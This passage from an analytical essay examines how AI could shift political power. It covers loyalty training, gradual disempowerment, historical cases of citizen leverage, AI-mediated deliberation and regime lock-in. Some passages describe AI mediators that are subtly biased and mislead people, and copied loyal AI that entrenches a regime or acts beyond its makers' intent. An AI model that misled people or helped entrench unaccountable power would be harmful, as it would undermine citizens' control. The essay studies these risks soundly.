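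Shulman also worries about rulers who use AI to make people loyal. A party might train AI to raise its members' scores on some measure of loyalty and choose its leaders from the highest scorers. Mikhail Gorbachev rose to the top of the Soviet Union while thinking that much about it was terrible, and he was unwilling to hold it together by force. A thorough enough loyalty system might keep anyone like him from reaching power.

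### Losing the state post by post

People may never get to weigh these arguments, because no one may ever propose giving AI power over the state. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence over the economy and the state without a seizure of power, as AI replaces them in many small steps. The 2015 Stratfor essay also predicted that voters would lose power gradually, but it attributed the loss to voters' belief that machines knew better, which gradual disempowerment does not require.

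Kulveit and colleagues think governments stay fairly close to what people want because of deliberate controls, such as voting, and because the state depends on people to pay taxes, serve in the police and army, and interpret the law. They think this dependence may matter more than the deliberate controls, and that AI could weaken all three parts of it. The roles of taxes and soldiers are familiar from oil states and mass armies. Kulveit and colleagues also fear that AI could draft and interpret laws so complex that citizens would need more AI to understand them.

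They identify three pressures on governments to replace people.

1. Rival states may gain an advantage by automating first.
2. AI could be faster than civil servants and, in the long run, cheaper.
3. Leaders may prefer officials who never build their own power base or object on grounds of conscience.

Suppose a tax office replaces its clerks with AI to save money. It can now check ten times as many returns, so the appeals tribunal receives ten times as many cases and buys software to draft its rulings. Members of parliament cannot read all the rulings, so they ask an AI to summarise them and base changes to the law on the summary. Each step is sensible, and elected politicians still have the final say, but they rely on software for everything they know about the rulings.

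Life in such a country might be good for a long time, with less crime, less petty corruption and better services. In the worst case that Kulveit and colleagues consider, the state eventually treats its citizens as a nuisance to manage. They also warn that fixing one problem can worsen another. For example, if the government taxes AI companies to support people without jobs, those people come to depend on the state as it stops needing them.

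The argument is weakest on how much competition would force governments to do. Democracies already keep slow human institutions such as juries, public hearings and elections, and their rivals have not overtaken them as a result. A rich country could probably afford to keep people in its planning offices too. War is different, because an army that waits for a person to approve each shot might lose to one that doesn't. Hendrycks and colleagues expect economic competition as well, since a country with more AI chips could run more AI workers. The pressure would therefore be uneven, and people might lose control of the army long before they lost control of the local council.

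Wiblin raised a similar doubt when he interviewed Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, for 80,000 Hours. He was not sure that foreign rivalry would be intense enough to make a prime minister take away people's political freedom. Duvenaud replied that pressure would also come from within the country, because people living on government payments would have the time and a strong reason to campaign for more, and governments might restrict protest to keep functioning. He thinks Canada ended its COVID lockdowns sooner than its health officials wanted because the economy needed people back at work. That is his impression of one case, and lockdowns were also unpopular with voters.

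Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much AI contributes to laws and court decisions, requiring human oversight of critical ones, and giving citizens AI delegates to argue for their interests. They expect limits on AI mainly to delay people's loss of influence, because a country that adopts limits when others don't may fall behind. They say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping that loss.

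### Kings without power and landowners without factories

Duvenaud compares humanity's possible future to what happened to two groups that once seemed to have all the power. English kings gradually became figureheads as important decisions moved to Parliament and the press. English aristocrats owned the land and had political connections, but he says they mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution and ended up slightly poorer.

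The comparison with kings is good on one point, that a formal final say gives very little power when others do the rest of the governing. The British monarch still has to approve every law, but no monarch has refused since Queen Anne in 1708. Ministers advise the monarch, Parliament writes the laws and officials carry them out. Voters could end up in much the same position if AI took over those three roles.

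The comparison with English kings is less useful for explaining how power shifts. The kings never had complete power, since they had long needed Parliament's consent to many taxes. Parliament used that leverage, and in the 1640s it fought a war against the king and won. The people who took over wanted power for themselves. AI systems might have no such ambition, in which case the people who control them would be more likely to gain power.

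The aristocrats did better than Duvenaud suggests. The Duke of Bridgewater opened a canal in 1761 to carry coal from his mines, and families who owned land under growing cities became very rich. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that until about 1880 more than half of Britain's wealthiest men were landowners. Their real decline began when cheap foreign grain pushed down farm rents, more than a century after James Watt patented his steam engine. For much of that time they also had enough power in Parliament to pass laws that favoured them, including tariffs on imported grain.

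Landowners profited from industry when they owned something it needed, such as coal or building land. Most people today own very little that AI companies need, apart from whatever their governments hold for them. Norway's oil fund shows that voters can collectively acquire a share of new wealth. If AI brings change much faster than steam did, voters might have far less than a century to acquire theirs.

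Wiblin objected that if people own the AI systems, the profits will go to people. Duvenaud answered that ordinary investors could not buy shares directly in some leading AI companies at the time. He also told 80,000 Hours that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people would lose even a small income from the machine economy, but he worries that they would have no way to defend it. Figurehead kings have lived very comfortably, but one royal family is cheap to support, and several European countries have abolished their monarchies.

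### Would the public accept it?

Answers to this question vary a lot with its wording. In a 2025 survey, the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in various activities. Most said it should have no role in deciding how to govern the country. But most accepted at least a small role in looking for fraud in government benefit claims, which is the kind of work Robodebt did.

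In 2021 Spain's IE University asked people in eleven countries how they would feel about reducing the number of members of their national parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. In Europe 51% were in favour. Support was 66% in Spain, while 69% of British respondents were against. In China 75% were in favour, and in the United States 60% were against. The question combined two proposals, so some supporters may only have wanted fewer politicians.

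In a German experiment published in 2020, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked people how legitimate they found different ways of deciding the European Union's budget. Participants tended to reject AI as the sole decision-maker. When politicians and AI decided together, participants considered the process and its results about as legitimate as those of the existing system, although they thought it gave citizens less of a say.

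IE University had also asked Europeans in 2019 about letting an AI make important decisions about running their country, and only 25% were in favour. The rise to 51% two years later is probably due more to the different question than to a change in opinion. The surveys suggest that many people will accept AI as an assistant to government and far fewer as its head. They show less about how people would react to gradual disempowerment, because nobody would ever ask them whether they wanted it.

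### Helping citizens to decide

AI could also advise citizens instead of rulers. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published an experiment with an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. They named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who based his theory of democracy on reasoned discussion. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part, mostly in small groups that discussed divisive questions in writing.

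Each member of a group first wrote an opinion. A language model then drafted many statements that might express the group's common ground. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The members criticised the winning statement, and the system used their criticisms to write a new one.

In some groups, the researchers also asked one member to write statements for everyone. People preferred the AI's version 56% of the time and rated it clearer and less biased. Members' views tended to move closer together, and the revised statements took account of minority criticisms. The advantage is modest, though, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, so a skilled professional might have done better.

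The system did not check whether what people wrote was true, so a group could agree on something false. Whoever controls a mediator could also slightly bias its statements, and persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people are bad at noticing when an AI misleads them. A group could protect itself by comparing statements from several mediators or by voting on whether to accept the final text.

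A 2025 trial in Kentucky did something similar with a whole community. Nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green used an online platform to propose ideas for the area's future and vote on one another's proposals. They cast more than a million votes, and AI tools from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, sorted and summarised the results. More than 2,000 ideas won the support of at least 80% of those who voted on them.

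No town hall meeting could have handled so many proposals. But residents chose whether to take part, so those who did may not have been typical, and agreeing on a list of improvements is easier than agreeing on who should pay for them. Local leaders could also ignore the results, and residents' best protection against that was still their vote in the next election.

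## What the cases share, and how far they can guide us

The people of Bowling Green had some power over their leaders because those leaders would need their votes. In many of the earlier cases, people without a vote gained power over rulers who needed something else from them, such as their labour or willingness to fight. The last column of the table assumes full automation, with machines also doing the policing and fighting.

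| Case | What people could withhold, or rulers could see | Which way power moved | Evidence for the mechanism | Under full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First grain states | Rulers could see and take stored grain | To rulers | Good on the crop, weaker on taxation | Survives, since AI makes wealth easier to find |
| Early councils | Knowledge of the harvest, and the option of leaving | To councils, then back to rulers who had officials | Correlations | Disappears if AI can track income and people |
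| Greek democracies | Service as infantry and rowers | To male citizens, then to Macedon and Rome | Good sources, few cities | Service loses its value, but conquest remains possible |
| Black Death | Scarce labour | To workers in the west, to lords in the east | Fairly good for Germany, disputed elsewhere | Disappears |
| Industry and the vote | Labour and public order | To the middle class, later to workers | Good for 1831, disputed overall | Strikes lose their force, and so do riots if machines can stop them |
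| Mass armies | Willingness to fight | To men, where reform had already begun | Moderate | Disappears |
| Soldiers facing protesters | Obedience | To protesters, sometimes | Suggestive | Survives only if machines can refuse orders |
| Oil states | Little, since rulers had other income | Stayed with rulers | Fairly good since about 1980, still contested | Spreads to more countries |
| Printing and radio | Rulers could control what people heard, or fail to | To princes and city councils, later to the Nazis | Good for radio, less certain for printing | Survives |
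| Soviet computer planning | Cooperation and honest figures | Stayed with ministries | One case | Disappears if machines run the factories |

As the last column shows, most of what helped ordinary people worked because rulers needed those people. Full automation would end that need, but much of what helped rulers would remain, including wealth that is easy to find, income that does not come from taxpayers and control over what people hear.

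Leverage does not explain everything, though. Estonian serfs and Soviet soldiers were badly needed but gained no political rights as a result. Men in Britain and the United States kept the vote after the draft ended. New Zealand's women won the vote in 1893 after years of petitions, without a mass war that made the government depend on them.

The end of the draft removed only one kind of leverage. Full automation would take away people's leverage as workers, soldiers and taxpayers at roughly the same time, and no democracy has been through that. The table is also biased toward cases in which leverage mattered, because it draws on the work of writers who suspected that it does and who would tend to look for such cases.

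### Why democracies arose, and why they last

The factors that create a democracy may differ from those that sustain it. In his review of the research, von Knebel separates the two and asks how automation would affect each.

| | Explanation | What automation might do |
|---|---|---|
| Why they arose | Growth narrowed the gap between rich and poor, and the rich could move their wealth abroad | Growth continues, but fewer people own the wealth |
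| | Rulers needed large armies and money for wars | Rulers need fewer soldiers, though perhaps still taxes |
| | Employers needed educated workers | A few experts are enough, and later perhaps none |
| Why they last | Democracies grow faster and may innovate more | AI does the research under any regime |
| | Democracies tend to win their wars | Soldiers' loyalty matters less |
| | Democracies handle information better and correct mistakes | Autocrats use AI to do the same |

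Some of these explanations are weaker than others. Von Knebel himself points out that schooling takes decades to produce benefits and that these spread across the whole economy, so a single factory owner had little to gain from it. The evidence on innovation is mixed. One study of 132 countries over 37 years found autocracies less innovative, while others found no link between autocracy and innovation.

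Democracy's growth advantage is real but modest. Acemoglu and three colleagues estimated in 2019 that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20% over around 25 years, or about 0.7% a year. If AI made countries with more chips grow several percentage points faster than the rest, this advantage would matter little.

Democracies' advantage in war might survive better than von Knebel suggests. They may win more often because they choose their wars more carefully, since opponents of a war can speak up and leaders who lose a war have to face the voters. This care depends on elections rather than on human soldiers, but voters might become less careful if none of their own people died in the fighting.

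He thinks AI is most likely to erase the advantage in handling information. It would help less with the dictator's habit of punishing people who bring bad news. A ruler like that could easily end up with an AI trained to please him.

Von Knebel doubts that elites' fear of revolt was "the driving force" behind modern democracy and gives more weight to rulers' need for armies. His main evidence is that countries with heavily armed citizens are not reliably more democratic. Acemoglu and Robinson, by contrast, treated reforms in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden as attempts by elites to head off unrest. Earl Grey, the prime minister behind the Reform Act of 1832, reportedly said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

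That is a weak test of Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, which is about how much trouble people can cause. Crowds can cause trouble without guns, and the Swing rioters mostly used fire. Von Knebel also concentrates on reforms that rulers led. Fear of revolution would be hardest to see in these cases, because a reform granted in time to prevent a revolution leaves none for historians to find.

The answer affects when AI might threaten democracy. If elites gave way because they were afraid, the technologies to worry about are cheap surveillance and automated policing, which could arrive long before machines do most jobs. If they gave way because they needed soldiers and educated workers, democracies are probably safer until automation has gone much further.

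One study that von Knebel cites should temper hopes that AI will protect democracies by making them rich. It found that richer countries were less likely to start sliding towards autocracy, but wealth did not help once the slide had begun. Only about a fifth of the democracies that started to slide avoided a breakdown. The *Journal of Democracy* essay on why democracies survive reached a much more optimistic conclusion, perhaps because it defined the start of a slide differently.

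### Few cases, and not independent ones

Von Knebel admits that small samples and rival explanations make it hard to generalise. The samples are also smaller than they look, because countries copy, conquer and frighten one another, so their cases are not independent. Communist governments fell one after another in 1989, and votes for all men spread quickly around 1918. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, who asked whether societies that share a custom had invented it separately or learned it from each other.

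A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the damage. If *n* cases come in clusters of *m*, and *ρ* measures how alike the cases in a cluster are (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent cases. Ingesson and colleagues had 47 extensions of the franchise. If these came in waves of six and *ρ* was 0.5, they would be worth about 13 independent cases. Both of those numbers are invented, and the researchers did run checks of their own, but 13 cases would be very few for separating the effects of war, conscription, wealth and imitation.

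None of the past cases includes full automation, which is a more basic problem than the small sample and one that a bigger sample would not fix. Labour's lowest share of national income in these cases was 45%, in Britain in the 1840s, compared with 10% in the earlier example of an automated economy.

Suppose historians found that democracies broke down at a rate of 1% a year where labour's share was 65%, and 1.5% a year where it was 45%. Extending a straight line through those points to a share of 10% gives a risk of about 2.4% a year. But elites might tolerate voters only while labour's share stays above 20%. That theory would fit the same data but imply a far higher risk at 10%. No amount of extra evidence from between 45% and 65% could show which theory is right.

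In the 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief compared human workers to horses, the only workers whose labour has ever lost most of its market value. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could not vote, own shares or organise, so their case mostly shows what happens to a workforce that depends entirely on its usefulness.

### Choosing a history that suits the argument

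With so few close precedents, people can largely choose the one they like. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied this in *Analogies at War* (1992), about the American decision to fight in Vietnam. Officials compared Vietnam with Korea, with the appeasement of Hitler at Munich and with the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. George Ball, a senior diplomat who opposed the war, relied on the French example, but his colleagues dismissed it.

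Khong thought the analogies helped shape the officials' decision, rather than merely justifying one they had already made. The Korean comparison suggested that American troops could save the south but that attacking the north too hard would bring China into the war, which helps to explain why President Johnson escalated gradually. People tended to choose comparisons for superficial similarities and keep them despite contrary evidence, so an analogy can mislead even someone who uses it in good faith.

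In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the historians Richard Neustadt and Ernest May recommended writing down both the differences and the likenesses between two cases before drawing any lesson. They discussed the swine flu scare of 1976, when a soldier's death in New Jersey reminded American officials of the pandemic of 1918. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. One of its advisers, Russell Alexander, had asked beforehand what new evidence would change his colleagues' minds, and Neustadt and May thought everyone should ask this.

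People who compare AI with oil should be able to say what evidence would make them less confident in the comparison. They ought to become less confident if AI took over most office work and wages still kept their share of national income. People who expect nothing unusual should also be able to name a result that would worry them.

Public arguments about AI seldom go this way. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND report (Vermeer, 2024), collects some of the comparisons in use. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested an international body like the one that inspects nuclear sites. Mozilla, which makes open-source software, backed a call for openness and broad access, similar to the norms of the early internet. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from AI, called for a pause similar to one biologists observed in the 1970s.

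Vermeer compares the histories on the same points, including who led development and whether the technology depended on anything physical that governments could control. Nuclear weapons need materials that inspectors can track. President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only ten have ever built one, and one of those, South Africa, gave its bombs up. Encryption is mostly software, and American export controls failed to stop it spreading. The biologists' pause held because a fairly small group of researchers agreed on the risks, and about 140 people could settle the rules at a meeting in California in 1975. That sort of consensus had weakened by 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies.

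He concludes that none of the four technologies he studied matches AI perfectly and that the best guide depends on how AI turns out. The nuclear case is more useful if dangerous AI continues to need huge numbers of chips, but encryption is a better warning if anyone can copy a finished model. The same uncertainty affects the political cases. AI can resemble oil only as long as a few owners control it, because nobody can live off selling something that everyone can copy.

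History can also help without supplying a forecast. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop in which twelve participants imagined a good future with AI in 2045 and worked backwards to how it might have come about. They also read about monopolies, electricity and workers displaced by machines. The organisers thought that history made the discussion more realistic and more imaginative, because the past was so different from the present. They did not measure this, and suggested that later workshops should.

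### Does AI spread like a normal technology?

The most influential case for treating AI like earlier technologies is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It divides progress into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals and firms adopt those products, and society gradually reorganises around them. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a better model does not make society reorganise much sooner.

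Factories are their best historical example. Narayanan's presentation *AI as Normal Technology*, hosted by the World Bank, also compares AI with the electrification of industry. Power stations were selling electricity by the early 1880s, but American factories saw the main gains only in the 1920s. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old layout of shafts and belts. The gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt the factory around the flow of work.

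Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* gives an economic reason to expect something similar. It models what it costs a firm to automate jobs that involve looking at things. It predicts a burst of disruption as firms automate the tasks that are already worth automating, then a slower period in which further automation depends on cheaper AI or new kinds of business.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be gradual even if it improves very fast. They do not expect it to stop improving. They think the effects would be gradual even if AI started to improve itself, because a better design does not remove obstacles outside the machine. American air traffic control, for example, still runs partly on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are well known.

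This makes the theory hard to test by watching AI get better, since they say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind. They have made some predictions that could fail, including that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI beat professional fundraisers by a wide margin, is already some evidence against that prediction. But the donors gave away only part of a £1 bonus, which is a small sacrifice and one they may have been glad to make.

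They also concede that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *AI is not normal technology*, suspects that their essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and admits wanting that too.

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, but they compare it to electricity and expect profound effects. A technology that is normal in their sense can still be hard on workers, as the early factory machines were when they left British wages flat for decades. The good news for democracy in their theory is that work would change over several decades, which would give voters longer to act before they lose their leverage.

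The theory is less reassuring about a coup. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asks whether AI is normal at all, and he finds the argument much more convincing on jobs than on dangerous uses. Kapoor and Narayanan, replying in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, accept that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. The same is true of a small group that wants to seize power, because it would not need to change the rest of the economy. Armies are slow bureaucracies in peacetime, but Ukraine has shown how quickly they adopt cheap machines in a war.

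Kapoor and Narayanan would answer such threats by building many separate defences across society. They distrust plans to keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because such plans rely on a single barrier. Their distrust fits what the historical cases suggest about power, since whoever controls that barrier also decides who can use AI.

### Colonised peoples as a precedent

Carvalho (2025), an economist at Oxford, draws a much darker comparison in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, which names four features that set AI apart from earlier machines.

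- It automates thinking. Displaced factory workers could move up to jobs that needed more intelligence, but there may be no higher rung left to climb to.
- It is general. No machine of the Industrial Revolution could do such a wide range of tasks.
- It works anywhere in the world as soon as someone downloads it or connects to it, so a few companies could supply much of the world's mental labour.
- It matters to national security all the time, whereas governments took over factories mainly during major wars.

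Steam and electricity were general too, and the telegraph crossed oceans, so the list is more convincing as a whole than item by item. It also leaves out the possibility that AI takes over thinking before robots can do physical work, which would give the electricians who keep the data centres running considerable leverage. Carvalho's political argument depends on robots as well as AI. With both, he writes, rich and poor would no longer need each other, and elites would have reason to undo reforms like public education. He also fears that people who cannot compete with AI will stop learning difficult skills, which would make them easier to replace.

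He thinks the closest precedent would be the colonization of indigenous societies, in which a technologically stronger group destroyed people's way of life and much of what gave it meaning. His milder example is the samurai, expert swordsmen who lost their position once conscripted peasants had modern rifles. He is describing a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with extreme consequences.

The colonial comparison is useful because colonisers did not all want the same thing. The historian Patrick Wolfe, whom Carvalho cites, argued that settlers in places like Australia wanted the land more than the labour of the people living on it. Aboriginal Australians were pushed aside, and many could not vote in national elections until 1962. In India, a small number of British officials relied on Indian clerks, soldiers and taxpayers. Indians could refuse to cooperate, and did so on a huge scale before independence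 in 1947.

The difference between India and Australia fits the argument about leverage, and colonial history comes closer than the other cases to showing what happens to people the powerful do not need. But population size could explain much of the difference, because Indians vastly outnumbered the British, while disease and violence had killed a large share of Aboriginal Australians. The colonisers were also foreigners who had never answered to the people they ruled. Citizens of a democracy start with votes, courts and property, and many of the people running AI companies are their neighbours or relatives. Colonial history is therefore better evidence of how badly things can go for people without leverage than of how likely citizens are to lose theirs.

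In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) object to sweeping forecasts in general. They complain that writers on AGI treat it like an alchemist's solvent that will dissolve human institutions and leave pure progress behind. Carvalho's scenario has some of the same weakness. It moves rather quickly from elites no longer needing democratic institutions to those institutions breaking, when courts, parties and unions would presumably resist.

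### A century of change in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that speed alone could make AI unlike earlier technologies. The number of human researchers and their output grow slowly, so the world's total research effort rises by less than 5% a year. They estimated in 2025 that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about 4.5 times a year, and that better methods contributed a further factor of roughly 3 a year in training and another 3 afterwards. Multiplied together, these come to about 40 times a year, which they round down to "more than 30". If AI can eventually replace researchers, they expect it to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

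To show what that could mean, they imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. The first atomic bomb falls three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that having to decide within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

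Politics had far longer to adapt to past changes in technology than to AI. The pairs of events below are only a rough guide, because historians dispute how much each technology contributed.

| Technology | Starting point | Later political event | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | About 10,000 BC | First states, about 3000 BC | 7,000 years |
| Printing | About 1450 | Levellers demand the vote for most men, 1647 | 200 years |
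| Steam | Watt's patent, 1769 | All British men get the vote, 1918 | 150 years |
| Military railways | French campaign in Italy, 1859 | Votes for all men spread after the First World War | 60 years |
| German radio | First regular broadcasts, 1923 | Nazi broadcasts shift votes, 1933 | 10 years |

Most of the technologies took generations to affect politics because they worked by changing how people farmed, worked or fought. Radio was faster, which suggests that a technology can affect politics quickly when one government controls a network that people already use. Britain took 86 years to get from the Reform Act of 1832 to votes for all men. At ten times the speed, it would have had less than nine years, or about two parliaments, to make the same change.

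There was plenty of evidence of fast AI progress in 2026, but much of it came from companies that sell AI. In May, Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from one prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines, that students often build simple operating systems, and that Google had not released the code. They still counted it as part of the growing evidence that AI can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

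Makrehchi suggests several signs that would show AI has broken with the usual pattern. One is AI that improves its own training without human oversight. METR estimates that AI has helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic, which is a step toward that, although people still oversee the work. Another sign is change that overwhelms job markets, schools and courts within months. The effects on employment are far smaller and are clear only among the youngest workers in the most exposed jobs. In 2026, therefore, AI was changing much faster in the laboratory than in the economy.

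Narayanan and Kapoor would expect that gap. More surprisingly, so would MacAskill and Moorhouse, who agree that people and institutions do not speed up when technology does. In their thought experiment, technology speeds up so much that it is as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They give the example of American regulators, who met to approve a COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out.

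The two pairs draw opposite conclusions from this slowness. Narayanan and Kapoor think it holds AI back, because a hospital or a bank will not use AI until its rules and staff are ready. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it puts institutions at a disadvantage, because a parliament that meets at its usual pace has to deal with far more. Both can be right about different parts of society, since slow institutions delay AI where it needs their permission but fall behind where it does not, such as when a company builds its own robots and data centres.

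Another uncertainty is whether AI can learn enough inside a laboratory to do most jobs. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, raises the possibility that nobody can develop AGI in a laboratory alone. If AI has to learn on the job, it could advance only as fast as employers adopt it, and voters would see the change coming.

### Would lock-in end the reversals?

Almost every political change in the cases above could eventually be reversed. Athens lost its democracy and regained it several times, and Germany became a democracy again after the Nazis. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could cause lock-in by removing the things that have usually ended regimes. Under lock-in, the processes that used to change a regime or set of values no longer work.

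Dictators grow old, and their supporters lose faith or change sides, but a regime could save a perfectly loyal AI and keep replacing its soldiers and officials with copies of it. Surveillance and reliable lie detection would help the regime find opponents before they could organise. Other countries have brought down many governments, but a single world government would have no foreign enemies. Even people's wish for change might fade if rulers learned to shape what the next generation wants.

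A small risk of lock-in can matter more than the rates at which countries have switched between regimes. Suppose that 1% of democracies break down each year and 2% of autocracies become democracies. In the long run, two-thirds of countries will be democracies. Now suppose that another 1% of autocracies become permanent each year. After about 250 years, half of all countries are permanently autocratic and only about 37% are democracies, and eventually no democracies remain. A historian who had observed only the period before lock-in became possible would have no reason to predict this decline.

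These rates are invented, and nobody knows whether lasting lock-in is possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that religions and constitutions have lasted for centuries partly because people can copy a text without changing it. But readers have repeatedly reinterpreted those texts. The Supreme Court, for example, read the American constitution as permitting racial segregation in 1896 and as forbidding it in public schools in 1954. A copied AI would be harder to reinterpret because it would apply the rules itself. It could still meet situations its makers had not imagined, and its loyalty might then lead it to act in ways they did not intend.

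Democracies could use the same tools to protect themselves, for example with AI soldiers that refuse illegal orders. In the example above, if democracies locked themselves in as often as autocracies did, many would survive for good. But voters would then bind people not yet born. If machines had enforced the American constitution exactly as its framers understood it in 1787, slavery would have been much harder to abolish.
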